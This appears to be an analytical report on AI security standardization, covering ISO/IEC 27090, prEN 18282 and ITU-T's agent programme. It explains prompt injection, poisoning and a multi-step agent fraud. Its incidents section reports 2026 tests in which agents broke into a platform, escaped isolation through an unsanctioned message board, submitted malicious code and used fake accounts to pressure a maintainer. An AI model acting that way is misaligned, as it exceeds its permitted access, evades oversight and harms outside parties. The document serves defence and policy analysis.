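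The ISO/IEC 27091 project began on 3 February 2023, nine months after the vote on ISO/IEC 27090. It was still on its second working draft in March 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC WD 27091.2*. That October, SC 27 moved the DIS deadline to 3 November 2025 and the publication deadline to 3 November 2026.

After that the work sped up. ISS lists the DIS vote as closing on 26 February 2026, and its later entry, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091*, gives 13 July 2026 as the date ISO registered the final draft. That was four and a half months after the vote, compared with eight months for ISO/IEC 27090. The privacy text is shorter, at 31 pages in the DIS, and has had three editors rather than one, which may or may not explain the faster pace.

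ISS still had the project at that stage in October 2026. To be published by 3 November, ISO/IEC 27091 would have had to complete the last steps in 16 weeks, about half the time ISO/IEC 27090 took. At the same pace as ISO/IEC 27090, it would come out in mid-February 2027.

### prEN 18282: requirements for the AI Act

The draft European standard prEN 18282 goes furthest towards testable requirements for the attacks described in ISO/IEC 27090. CEN and CENELEC are writing it at the European Commission's request. It is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to withstand attempts to manipulate them.

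The European draft has the same starting point as ISO/IEC 27090. Van der Veer told OWASP's board that the AI Exchange had contributed to both. OWASP says he is a co-editor in the European working group, which makes his claim about the European text easier to believe, at least for the version that existed then. The working group has since rewritten the draft, and no one has published a comparison of the new version with OWASP's guide.

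The link to ISO/IEC 27090 is easier to see, because the definitions of data poisoning and model theft in the sample published by iTeh Standards are adapted from that standard's DIS, with notes on what the European editors changed. The sample's definition of data poisoning includes tampering with material that a system looks up during use. The notes don't list this among the changes, so the DIS probably included it too. Under this definition, someone who plants a false document in a company's search index is poisoning data, even if nobody trains a model on it. If the document contains instructions, the same act can also be an indirect prompt injection.

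The two texts differ in what they do with these attacks:

| | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Guidance | Requirements, with guidance in annexes |
| Main users | Any organization that develops or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| For each attack | About a page on the threat, its consequences, detection and mitigation | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it |
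| Testing | No clause of its own | A clause on types of test, attackers' knowledge and acceptance criteria |
| Link to the AI Act | No annex on it | An annex that matches clauses to the law |

According to its scope, the European draft, prEN 18282, provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might read in ISO/IEC 27090 how applicants could deceive the software and which measures help against this. Judging by the headings in prEN 18282, the company would also have to identify the relevant attacks, decide how much knowledge to assume the attacker has, run the tests, compare the results with acceptance criteria, and document all of this.

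The assumption about how much the attacker knows can determine a test's result. In tests of the MELON defence, attackers who knew the design succeeded more often. A provider that could leave this assumption unstated would prefer to report the lower attack success rate.

It is unclear how objective the acceptance criteria will be. According to the table of contents in iTeh Standards' copy, the part on these criteria shares page 39 with the end of the testing clause and the beginning of the next one. That leaves only a few lines, too few to set a pass mark for every attack and every kind of system, so providers will probably set their own limits and justify them. Threats to generative AI, including language models, get little more than a page, while data poisoning gets about two.

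The draft also allows a provider to replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, as long as the technical documentation justifies it. This is sensible, because attackers might soon beat any particular defence against prompt injection that a rule required. However, an authority will often have to judge the quality of an argument instead of checking a test result. A provider with neither test results nor an argument would still fail, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 sets no requirements that a provider could fail.

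### Why Europe wrote its own text

Europe could have adopted ISO/IEC 27090. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is supposed to consider relevant international standards, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. No public document explains why the committee wrote prEN 18282 instead.

The main reason for a separate European standard is probably that ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, and a provider cannot prove that it meets a legal obligation by following optional recommendations. ISO/IEC 27090 also focuses on the system's owner, while the AI Act is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people. In addition, ISO/IEC 27090 was already behind schedule when the European project started in October 2024.

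JTC 21 put ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, to a vote for direct adoption, but ETUC notes that it does not cover everything the AI Act requires of a quality management system. The committee therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, to cover those requirements.

The Commission reviewed a working version of the cybersecurity draft in 2025 and found that it needed a series of improvements before it could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team had to rewrite it. Since even a draft that Europeans had written for the AI Act fell short, an international guidance standard with no reference to the Act would have had very little chance of giving that presumption.

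The rewrite delayed the draft's public enquiry by more than eight months, from the planned date of 27 August 2025 to 7 May 2026. National bodies then collected comments, in Germany until 15 July, according to DIN (2026). Public catalogues do not show the outcome. The planned publication date is 12 January 2027.

European committees have also shortened the remaining steps. Under exceptional rules adopted in October 2025, a draft that does well in the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The rules cover the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act, including prEN 18282. WG 4 spent eight months revising ISO/IEC 27090 after the equivalent ballot. The European route can save much of that time, but if an expert found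 a serious weakness in prEN 18282 during the enquiry, it may stay in the published standard until the second edition.

After prEN 18282 is published, the Commission must still cite it in the Official Journal before it creates a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 is the only guide to how long that takes. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited in April 2027. It may well take longer, because the Commission has already sent the text back once.

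## Standards work on the security of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

The insurer in the earlier example made its claims assistant safe mainly by removing its power to act. Many companies instead want an AI agent, which pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on other systems. ISO/IEC 27090 covers part of what can go wrong with agents. SC 27 and SC 42 have started little public work on the rest, but a committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has started a great deal.

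### What changes when a model can act

ITU-T's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), from the union's standards arm, defines an agent as software that "interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions". It often does so by calling on outside tools or other agents, and it acts on behalf of users. Compared with a chatbot, this adds four things that matter for security:

- An agent uses delegated credentials. It logs in to other systems with a password or digital token from a person or company, and those systems may not be able to tell whether the employee or the agent acted.
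- It makes tool calls. The model writes a request such as "pay invoice 118", and ordinary software carries it out. A wrong answer from a chatbot does no harm until somebody relies on it, but a wrong tool call can move money at once.
- It may have persistent memory, meaning notes that it saves and reads again in later sessions. A false note can affect a task weeks after the e-mail it came from.
- It may exchange messages with other agents. An agent that cannot make payments can perhaps ask one that can, so an attacker who controls the weaker agent may gain some of the stronger one's powers.

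### Four permitted steps and one fraud

Suppose the insurer later introduces two agents to deal with repair garages. The mail agent reads e-mails from garages, keeps notes and maintains the supplier records. The payment agent pays invoices of up to €2,000. Under the insurer's finance rules, nobody who changes a supplier's bank details may also trigger a payment to that supplier. A fraudster then breaks into a garage's mailbox and writes to the insurer that the garage has changed banks.

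| Day | What happens | Why the insurer's software permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mail agent saves the new account number as a note | It may keep notes on correspondence |
| 8 | An employee asks for up-to-date supplier records, and the mail agent copies the number into the garage's record | It may edit supplier records |
| 9 | The mail agent tells the payment agent that an invoice for €1,800 is due | It may report invoices that are due |
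| 9 | The payment agent finds a genuine invoice, an approved supplier and a matching account number, and pays | It may pay such invoices |

Each step passes its own check, but the steps together break the finance rule, because the mail agent both changed the bank details and triggered the payment. Software that enforces the rule by comparing account names would not detect this, because the log lists the change under the mail agent and the payment under the payment agent. If ten such invoices fall due, the fraudster receives €18,000 without any payment exceeding the limit.

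A prompt injection filter has little to detect here because the e-mail contains a false statement rather than an instruction, and honest garages send statements of the same kind.

The insurer can more easily track where information came from than forbid harmful combinations of steps, which are too numerous to list by hand. With 40 permitted actions, there are 1,600 possible sequences of two steps and 64,000 of three. The insurer's software could mark the account number as "received by e-mail, unconfirmed" and carry that mark into the note and the supplier record. The payment system would then block payments to a marked account until an employee had telephoned the garage on a known number. Ordinary software has to attach and carry the mark, because a model might leave out the mark when it copies the number.

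### How far ISO/IEC 27090 reaches

Two threats in ISO/IEC 27090, prompt injection and output injection, apply directly to agents. Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model can act on the injected text, and output injection matters because a tool call is output that other software trusts. The DIS seems to have defined data poisoning broadly enough to include material a system looks up during use. If the standard kept that definition, the false note in the example also resembles data poisoning. A security team that worked through the standard would therefore have good reason to ask who can write to an agent's memory.

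The standard's coverage of the later steps is less clear. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* mentions neither multi-step execution nor agent identity, but it names only eight of at least a dozen threats, so the standard may still cover them. It does report that the standard excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems.

Only one public source, a vendor brief by Cowper, describes multi-step execution as outside the scope. Cowper addressed the brief to SC 27 in May 2026 as input for a revision or a companion Technical Report. His company sells AgenticRail, a program that checks each step of an agent's work before the step runs. The brief lists four gaps in the final draft, and each matches a feature of AgenticRail. Agent identity is not among them, so apparently no reader of the draft has publicly called it missing.

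The first gap is replay, in which an attacker resubmits a valid earlier step, for example to repeat a payment. According to Cowper, the draft treats prompt injection as a matter of single requests and has no category for replay. Neither ISO's description nor IsecT's mentions replay. But replay is an old attack on computer networks, so the standard's annex on conventional attacks may cover it. AgenticRail uses old remedies against it. It accepts each request number only once, rejects requests with a time stamp more than five minutes off, and checks that steps arrive in order.

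Cowper also wants a signed record of every decision before the action takes place. He reports that clause 7 includes audit logging but sets no format, timing or protection against tampering for the logs. This is probably accurate, but a guidance standard can reasonably omit those details. His proposal is still useful because an investigator with a log of only completed actions cannot distinguish a check that refused an action from one that never ran.

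A related gap is the detection of changes to those records. In AgenticRail, each record includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering a record breaks its link to the next. No public description of ISO/IEC 27090 mentions such a chain. ISO/IEC 27001 already has a control on producing and protecting logs but leaves the method to the organization. Someone who controlled all the records and the secret signing key could rebuild the whole chain unless an outsider had kept a copy of the latest fingerprint, so Cowper's claim that the chain needs no trusted third party is too optimistic.

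The remaining gap is that there is no way to close a finished sequence permanently, so someone who stole valid credentials could add steps afterwards. IsecT doesn't mention this either, but an ordinary access control measure, credentials that expire when the task ends, would have much the same effect.

The brief is useful as a list of details that the draft apparently left out, but it is weaker evidence that an organization using ISO/IEC 27090 together with ISO/IEC 27001 would be unprotected. The four measures also would not have stopped the garage fraud, because each step arrived once and in a permitted order. AgenticRail would have kept a good record of the theft without preventing it.

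### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

None of the eight threats named in ISO/IEC 27090 fits this case well, because the agents were the attackers. For OpenAI, the most relevant part would have been clause 5, on applying information security. It draws on familiar ISO/IEC 27001 controls for separating networks, keeping test systems apart from live ones, and monitoring. Hugging Face needed the same defences it would need against human intruders.

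Those controls help only if the risk assessment treats the agent itself as a possible attacker, and a team that starts from a list of outside attackers may overlook it. An agent with valid credentials is in much the same position as a dishonest employee, so IsecT's objection about insiders matters more for agents than for a model that only classifies photographs.

The other incident also happened in July, in a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access. The institute reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It found that no harm had resulted.

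The most relevant control for the institute is again a conventional one, a network rule that lets the agent reach only the addresses the test needs. The maintainer's main protection was careful review of code from strangers, which is part of secure development. The fake accounts were social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than computers. ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems, so it offers the maintainer little unless the project was part of an AI system. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it covers people outside the organization, but it gives no instructions for containing an agent.

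A control that applies to an incident would not necessarily have prevented it. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, but they communicated anyway. A standard for agents would therefore need to explain how to test isolation as well as recommend it.

### New proposals in ISO and IEC

ISO circulates a monthly list of new proposals. The table shows the SC 27 and SC 42 entries that relate to security or to assessing AI from the February, April, July and August lists (ISO, 2026).

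| Proposal | Subcommittee | Subject | Proposal ballot in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 26582 | SC 42 | Assessing whether an AI system functions correctly | 4 February to 30 April |
| ISO/IEC TS 27116-1 | SC 27 | A framework for multipurpose evaluation of security and privacy | Opened 1 April, target 24 June |
| ISO/IEC 26741 | SC 42 | Describing an AI system as the object of a conformity assessment | 22 April to 16 July |
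| ISO/IEC 25548 | SC 27 | A cybersecurity framework for smart cities | Opened 21 July, target 13 October |
| ISO/IEC 25545 | SC 27 | Security and privacy in edge computing | Closed 15 August |
| ISO/IEC 25857 | SC 27 | Guidance on social engineering threats | Closed 25 August |

The target dates fall exactly 12 weeks after the ballots opened, so they mark the end of voting on the proposals, not the publication of a standard. The lists don't include the results.

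No title in the table mentions agents, and neither do the titles of the two AI evaluation projects that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 already had under way in March. SC 27 and SC 42 may still be considering the subject. A proposal may have appeared in another month, and these lists don't cover preliminary studies, which come at an earlier stage.

Two of the proposals could still help. Guidance on social engineering is relevant to maintainers pressured by fake accounts, whether a person or an agent runs them. ISO/IEC 26741 may make it easier to define what to examine when assessing an agent. An agent consists of a model, memory, tools and permissions, and a change to any of these can make it dangerous.

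One proposal, ISO/NP 26983, does have "agent" in its title, but it comes from ISO/TC 307, ISO's blockchain committee, which is outside JTC 1. It would provide a governance framework for "Managing Agent Trustworthiness" using distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no single party controls. Its ballot opened on 7 August, with a target date of 30 October. The title does not specify AI agents, but it most likely refers to them.

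### The agent programme of ITU-T Study Group 17

ITU-T does its security work in Study Group 17 (SG17). Companies can back a project there in their own names, which JTC 1 does not allow. According to ITU-T (2026), SG17 provisionally agreed 20 new work items between 30 March and 2 April 2026. Six of them later became part of its agent programme. On 9 April it created a new group, Question 16, for the security of AI and AI agents. After its June meeting it had 25 work items on agents, 17 of them new.

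These eight show the range:

| Work item | Scope |
|---|---|
| X.sr-AI | Security requirements for AI systems in general, as a foundation for the work on agents |
| X.S-AIAI | Threats when an agent calls tools, other agents or reusable modules, and a standard workflow for such calls |
| X.SG-AIAD | Threats to an agent's data during perception, planning, memory, action and contact with other agents |
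| X.aaia-sec | Technical requirements for autonomous agents before launch and while they run, and for observing them |
| X.aiidm | A common data model that ties an agent's identity to its controller, its model and the policies that govern it |
| XSTR.aam | Verifiable declarations of an agent's identity, intent and permitted scope, including when agents delegate tasks |
| XSTR.magAI-behavior | Controls for emergent or misaligned behaviour by one or more agents |
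| XSTR.stv-OC | Threats and weaknesses in OpenClaw, a software framework for agents |

The items cover each part of the garage fraud separately. X.SG-AIAD deals with the false note, X.S-AIAI with the message to the payment agent, and the identity projects with whose authority each agent was using. None of the published scopes clearly covers a sequence in which every step is permitted.

The OpenClaw project best illustrates how a threat list for agents differs from the one in ISO/IEC 27090. It lists ten threats, including tool misuse, memory poisoning, leaks between sessions and tampering with message routing. Only one of the ten, prompt injection, is also among the eight threats that IsecT names.

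XSTR.magAI-behavior is the closest match for incidents like the two in July. It draws on what AI developers have published about the behaviour of their most advanced models. But it will be a Technical Report, which ITU-T classes as non-normative, so it cannot set binding requirements. The published scope of XSTR.aam includes "normative mechanisms", but it appears to be the same type of document, so SG17 will have to change either the scope or the document type.

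The June update gives no target dates for the 25 items. In the work programme, ITU-T's *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent* gives a target of the first quarter of 2028 for X.S-AIAI. For this kind of text, ITU-T's timing refers to "determination", the point at which a study group considers a draft ready for formal approval, and not to publication. X.sr-AI reached that point in June 2026, the only one of the 25 to do so.

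### Where the work may overlap

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a strategy to make SG17 a leader in AI security standards and to promote coordination with other organizations. These aims can conflict, because a committee that wants to lead has a reason to start its own projects before others do.

The most obvious overlap with SC 27 is SG17's X.sr-AI, which covers almost the same subject as ISO/IEC 27090. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, X.sr-AI will contain requirements, so the two texts could complement each other if they used the same definitions. If they don't, a supplier could have to explain to one customer why its definition of "data poisoning" differs from another customer's. SG17 is also working on methods for evaluating the security of agents, while SC 27 is adapting the Common Criteria to AI functions. Agents contain such functions, so a laboratory might one day have to choose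 between the two methods.

Some of the duplication may be inside SG17. Six of its 25 items deal with digital identity for agents, and two of those six are about decentralized identity, in which no central authority controls the identifiers. The blockchain committee's proposal could add a third text on a related subject. SG17 also asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical protocols, to consider drawing up a table of overlaps by 31 August 2026, acknowledging that the IETF knew its own projects best.

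ITU-T made a similar approach to ISO and IEC (ITU-T, 2026). On 30 July, its SG17 approved a statement to SC 27 and SC 42 that described its agent programme and invited them to join a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. The group covers terminology, trust models, identity and interoperability. SG17 had planned to launch it in Geneva on 9 July, with a first meeting in the autumn, probably in Paris, and a second on 19 January 2027. Anyone can attend free of charge. It is not publicly known whether SC 27 or SC 42 has accepted.

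Terminology would be a good place for the committees to start. SG17's definition of an agent requires "model-based reasoning", typically with a large language model. A definition based only on goals and actions would include much simpler software. If the committees chose different definitions, they could disagree about which products their standards cover before they even compared threats.

They also have an established way to avoid duplication by publishing one text under two numbers. In April 2026, SG17 scheduled a vote on X.1901, a common text with ISO/IEC 27566-1 on age checks. Its revision of X.1058 corresponds to ISO/IEC 29151 on protecting personal data. X.S-AIAI lists SC 27 as a liaison but has no equivalent ISO/IEC number, so for now SG17 appears to be writing it as a separate text.

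## Whether consensus standards are too slow for AI security

ITU-T's text on tool calls by AI agents should be ready for formal approval in early 2028, four years after researchers first tested attacks through such calls. ISO/IEC 27090 lagged behind research by similar amounts. The history of ISO/IEC 27090 suggests that consensus is fast enough to settle what the main attacks are and how they work, but too slow for advice on which defences currently work. Formal voting took up little of the time, though it often gets the blame.

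### When the attacks appeared

The vote on the Draft International Standard (DIS), which closed on 10 July 2025, was the last chance for national bodies to ask for changes. WG 4, the working group that wrote the text, could still act on their comments until ISO/IEC registered the final draft on 12 March 2026.

| Attack | First public description | Months left to change the text | Months until publication |
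|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | 42 | 49 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | 37 | 44 |
| Injection through an agent's tools | March 2024 | 24 | 31 |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | April 2025 | 11 | 18 |

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after other users had posted examples. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of tests in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction. The security company Invariant Labs then showed that the attacker can put the instruction in the tool's description, which an agent reads before deciding whether to use the tool.

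WG 4 could have covered all four, so the last column shows how long organizations waited for ISO/IEC guidance, not what the guidance leaves out. The July 2026 incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened four months after the text had closed, too late for WG 4 to cover them.

The age of the standard's text is a separate problem from what it omits. BSI released the DIS on 16 April 2025. Any passage left unchanged since then was 18 months old when ISO/IEC published the standard on 14 October 2026. It would be six and a half years old at a review in October 2031, and the review would only decide whether to start a revision. If the second edition then took as long as the first, it would appear in March 2036, when the passage would be almost 11 years old. That is close to the worst case, since the committee can start a revision before the review.

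### How other documents compare

| Document | Work became public | First edition | Months | Next edition | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | May 2022 | October 2026 | 53 | None planned publicly | |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | October 2019 | January 2024 | 51 | March 2025 | 14 |
| OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications | May 2023 | August 2023 | 3 | November 2024 | 15 |
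| ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI | May 2024 | April 2025 | 11 | December 2025 | 8 |
| ISO/IEC 27003, guidance on the ISMS | | 2017 | | 2027 (planned) | About 120 |
| ISO/IEC 27004, guidance on measurement | | 2016 | | 2027 (planned) | About 130 |

NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, does not need a vote of national bodies, yet its taxonomy took almost as long to get from first draft to first edition as ISO/IEC 27090 took from proposal to publication. Describing a new field carefully may take years, whoever does it. But NIST then needed only 14 months for the next edition, whereas the two older ISO/IEC guidance standards in the table will have gone about a decade between editions if ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 meets its targets.

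OWASP produced its list much faster because the list has a narrower purpose. It ranks ten risks for developers, and OWASP can publish it as soon as its volunteers are satisfied. No country has to adopt the list, and OWASP can remove a poor entry in the next version.

ETSI is the closest comparison because national standards organizations had to approve its second edition, a full European Standard. They did so within eight months of the first edition, a Technical Specification. But ETSI started from a code of practice that the UK government had already drafted and put out for consultation, which is why the table counts from May 2024. ETSI's document also consists of short requirements, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 has about a page on each threat. Even so, ETSI's dates show that a standard needing a national vote need not take years if work starts from a nearly finished text.

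### Where the time goes

The rules set minimum periods for votes and maximum periods for much of the work between them. Comparing these limits with the dates for ISO/IEC 27090 gives a rough idea of how much delay the committee and ISO could have avoided.

| Step | Weeks taken | Weeks allowed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end of committee comments to the DIS vote | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| DIS vote | 12 | 12 | 0 |
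| From the end of that vote to registration of the final draft | 35 | 16 | 19 |
| From registration to publication | 31 | 26 | 5 |

The 28 weeks in the first row consist of 4 to compile comments, 16 to finish the text and 8 for translation. The 4-week limit and both 16-week limits come from the 2026 Directives, and the rest from the rules in force at the time. None of this includes time to reach agreement, so the 52 weeks in the last column are an upper estimate. Without those 52 weeks, the standard would have come out in October 2025, still almost three and a half years after the proposal vote. Most of the remaining time went into the early drafts. ChatGPT appeared during that period, so the subject was changing while the experts wrote.

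Waiting for meetings probably explains part of the first row. WG 4 had not met by the April 2024 plenary, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 39th SC27 Plenary Apr 2024* (2024). SC 27's working groups have their main meetings about every six months, so a group that misses one can lose half a year unless its experts meet online in between. In 2024, WG 4 also lost its convenor, who had served for more than twelve years, and the successor took over that autumn's meetings "at very short notice".

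SC 27 records a reason whenever it extends a project. Its two sets of resolutions from 2024 contain eight nine-month extensions. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 asks for a ninth in its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026).

| Recorded reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| Technical work or agreement took longer | ISO/IEC 5181, 24760-4, 27017, 27109, 27115-1 |
| ISO's requirements on document type, title or scope | ISO/IEC 27024, 27103, 27701 |
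| Unforeseen circumstances | ISO/IEC 27091 |

A third of the extensions came from dealings with ISO's own staff. The central office rejected the final draft of ISO/IEC 27701, the privacy management standard, and required SC 27 to change its title and scope so that it stood alone instead of extending ISO/IEC 27001. The new version may well be more useful, but an earlier objection would have saved time. SC 27 also needed more time for ISO/IEC 27017, on cloud services, partly to keep its text consistent with ITU-T's.

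The experts are mostly volunteers or people whose employers lend their time, and they are in short supply. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 dropped two possible revisions because too few experts supported them. WG 4 abandoned a study that nobody had worked on for over a year. SC 27 also asked national bodies to remove people from its lists who no longer planned to take part.

Under the 2026 rules, the formal steps can take as little as half a year: eight weeks for the proposal ballot, 12 for the DIS vote and six for publication. This is possible only if the proposer brings a good draft, the chair skips the committee consultation, and the DIS vote leads to no technical changes. If it does, the final draft can add as much as 18 weeks, plus the time to revise the text. A standard on AI security will rarely get through without changes, but even with them, the votes do not account for four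 years.

### Stale text, high prices and false assurance

SC 27 has already had to deal with outdated security advice in one of its standards. ISO/IEC 9798-5, published in 2009, covers ways to prove an identity without revealing the secret behind it. An annex lists which settings give short, medium and long-term security. Canada pointed out that this guidance was out of date and contradicted the committee's own newer assessment. SC 27 agreed in April 2024 to revise the standard and planned to publish the revision in April 2027, so the outdated advice would stay in the published standard for three years after that decision.

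Slow standards are a bigger problem for AI security than for encryption. Encryption methods usually weaken slowly, and specialists can often predict this. But a filter against prompt injection may seem effective one month and fail almost completely the next, once somebody designs an attack for it.

The price of ISO/IEC 27090 makes outdated advice in it harder to spot. Its final draft cost from €233.60 through DIN, while the NIST, OWASP and ETSI documents are free. A researcher who breaks a defence can check within minutes whether OWASP recommends it, but has to pay to find out whether ISO/IEC 27090 does. Small companies may also rely on a summary or an old draft instead of buying the standard.

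But a standard can be written by consensus and still be free to read. In 2024, SC 27 asked ISO to make three of its documents free, including ISO/IEC 29100, the basic framework for privacy. It could ask the same for ISO/IEC 27090. ISO and its members get part of their income from sales, so they would need a reason to agree. Guidance is less useful when few people can read it, which is a fairly good reason.

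False assurance is the most serious of these objections. Suppose a supplier tells the insurer in 2030 that it has worked through every threat in ISO/IEC 27090:2026. The statement may be true, but much of the standard's text could be at least five years old, even though the year in the title suggests four. If attackers learned to beat the supplier's defence against prompt injection in 2027, the insurer is worse off than if it had received no statement, because without one it might have asked for a test.

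This can happen with any checklist, including OWASP's, but people are less likely to question one that carries the ISO name. At least organizations cannot be certified against the standard.

### Acceptance and stable terms

Agreement among many countries has value that a faster document cannot easily match. The ISO/IEC Directives refer to the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which gives International Standards a special status. Governments writing technical rules are generally supposed to start from relevant international standards instead of inventing their own. To earn that status, a standard must come from an open, transparent, consensus-based process. Some of the delay is therefore necessary for a standard to be usable in law, since a country that had no chance to comment would have good reason to ignore it.

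National bodies can also adopt an ISO/IEC text as their own standard, as India did with the 2020 report on trustworthy AI. A company that sells in ten countries then has only one set of definitions to deal with. The Europeans borrowed definitions from the DIS of ISO/IEC 27090 for prEN 18282, their draft for the AI Act, before the international standard was published, but they wrote their own requirements.

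Contracts need stable terms. If the insurer and its supplier sign a five-year contract that refers to ISO/IEC 27090:2026, both know which text applies throughout. A contract that refers to "the current version" of OWASP's AI Exchange is riskier, because volunteers could add a measure that puts the supplier in breach the next day. That guide has more than doubled in length since the end of 2024.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a contract can also cite a dated version of an open guide, such as one from OWASP, which gives the parties a fixed text for free. But they do not get evidence that many countries examined it, which may matter if a dispute reaches a judge who is unfamiliar with OWASP.

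Although ISO27001security criticizes the narrow scope of ISO/IEC 27090, it argues that a first edition gives later ones something to build on and that the best standards eventually stabilize whole markets. ISO/IEC 27001 supports that view, but it is too early to say whether ISO/IEC 27090 will.

### Do the threats outlast the attacks?

Defenders of slow standards often argue that the underlying kinds of attack remain even as particular attacks come and go. The eight threats that IsecT names in *ISO/IEC 27090* allow a rough test of this argument. If it is right, later attacks and findings should still fit those categories.

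| Threat | Described by | Later attack or finding | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2004 | Spectacles that fool face recognition | Yes |
| Data poisoning | 2006 | About 250 documents can be enough, whatever the model's size | Yes |
| Model inversion | 2014 | Recovering text from stored embeddings | Partly, since the attacker need not query the model |
| Model stealing | 2016 | Training a rival language model on another's answers | Yes |
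| Membership inference | 2016 | Comparing a record's loss across similar models | Yes |
| Model poisoning | 2017 | Tampered models in public collections | Yes |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | Instructions in a tool's description | Yes |
| Output injection | 2023 | A harmful tool call by an agent | Yes, if "output" includes tool calls |

Researchers had described six of the eight categories at least five years before the project began, and none has become obsolete. A committee can therefore safely take four years to write about categories like these.

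OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications gives some independent support for the view that the main categories of risk change fairly slowly. OWASP was free to replace the whole list in its November 2024 revision, but eight of the ten entries carried over from the first list, some under new or broader names. These included prompt injection, poisoning and the unsafe handling of output. The two new entries were leaks of a system's hidden instructions and weaknesses in the embeddings used for searching documents.

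The advice under the headings may go out of date sooner than the headings themselves. Souly and colleagues published their result on the 250 documents in October 2025, three months after the DIS vote had closed. If the page on data poisoning measures the danger by the share of training data an attacker controls, as was usual before, it understates the risk for large models. In the same month, Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt can defeat 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection. A page that recommended one of those defences by name would have been out of date a year before anyone could buy it. WG 4 still had five months to change both pages, though by then it was supposed to be dealing only with comments it had already received, and buyers can check whether it made the changes.

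A durable list can still be incomplete. The fraud with the insurer's two agents, where every step was permitted, does not fit any of the eight threats well, and neither does an agent that attacks somebody else. The claim about lasting categories is therefore right about the threats on the list, but it does not cover new kinds of threat. A standard can reduce both problems by explaining how an attack works and what a defence has to achieve, and leaving the choice of product or technique to something that changes faster.

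### What each remedy gives up

A Technical Specification needs only an eight-week ballot in the committee, but it has less standing than an International Standard and may not be the only specification on its subject. The ISO/IEC Directives allow competing specifications, so two groups could publish different definitions of data poisoning.

A Technical Specification needs one fewer ballot than an International Standard, but it can still be slow because the experts have to agree on it. In October 2024, SC 27 expected to publish ISO/IEC TS 27115, on the security of complex systems, in February 2026. In March 2026, SC 27's Working Group 3 proposed splitting it into three parts, due in June 2027, October 2028 and April 2029.

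A Publicly Available Specification is quicker still. The committee can write one itself or adopt a document from an outside organization, and approval takes only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. The specification lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert or withdraw it. That limit suits advice on defences fairly well, because the text cannot stay in force for 15 years without anyone revisiting it. The drawback is that a bare majority of the countries voting can approve an ISO/IEC document that the others think is wrong.

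Shorter deadlines work only if someone is willing to refuse additions to the scope, even good ones. SC 27 rarely used JTC 1's old 18- and 24-month tracks. When it chose the 24-month track in April 2024 for an amendment on digital signatures, the experts widened the scope, and within six months the planned publication date had slipped from May to November 2026.

The new 36-month limit that Rossi announced for reaching the approval stage would hardly have sped up ISO/IEC 27090, which would have needed the 12-month extension and then met the deadline with seven weeks to spare. A tighter limit could force committees to publish sooner, but automatic cancellation hurts the users waiting for the text at least as much as the people who were late.

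WG 4 can start revising ISO/IEC 27090 before 2031. The new Directives let a committee begin a revision as soon as the current text reaches the DIS stage, before that edition is published. ISO/IEC 27090 took about 35 months to reach that stage. If WG 4 always started the next edition then, it could publish a new one roughly every three years without working any faster.

Developing two editions at once would require experts for both, and the project had only one named editor for the first. Users would also have to update contracts, training and risk registers more often. An amendment takes less work because only the part being changed is open for comment. WG 4 could use one to add a section on agents without changing the rest. ISO and IEC allow two amendments before a new edition becomes necessary, and widening the scope requires a two-thirds majority.

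Small questions about a standard can now be answered faster through a clarification. A testing laboratory or a national body can request one, and the responsible group has four weeks to answer once it accepts the request. ISO or IEC then posts the answer on its website. A clarification could confirm, for instance, that a passage on prompt injection also applies to text in a tool's description, but it cannot add a new threat or measure.

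The standard could stay stable if it contained only definitions, explanations of how each attack works and requirements for what a defence must achieve. For current techniques and test results, it would refer to a separate guide that is updated whenever the evidence changes.

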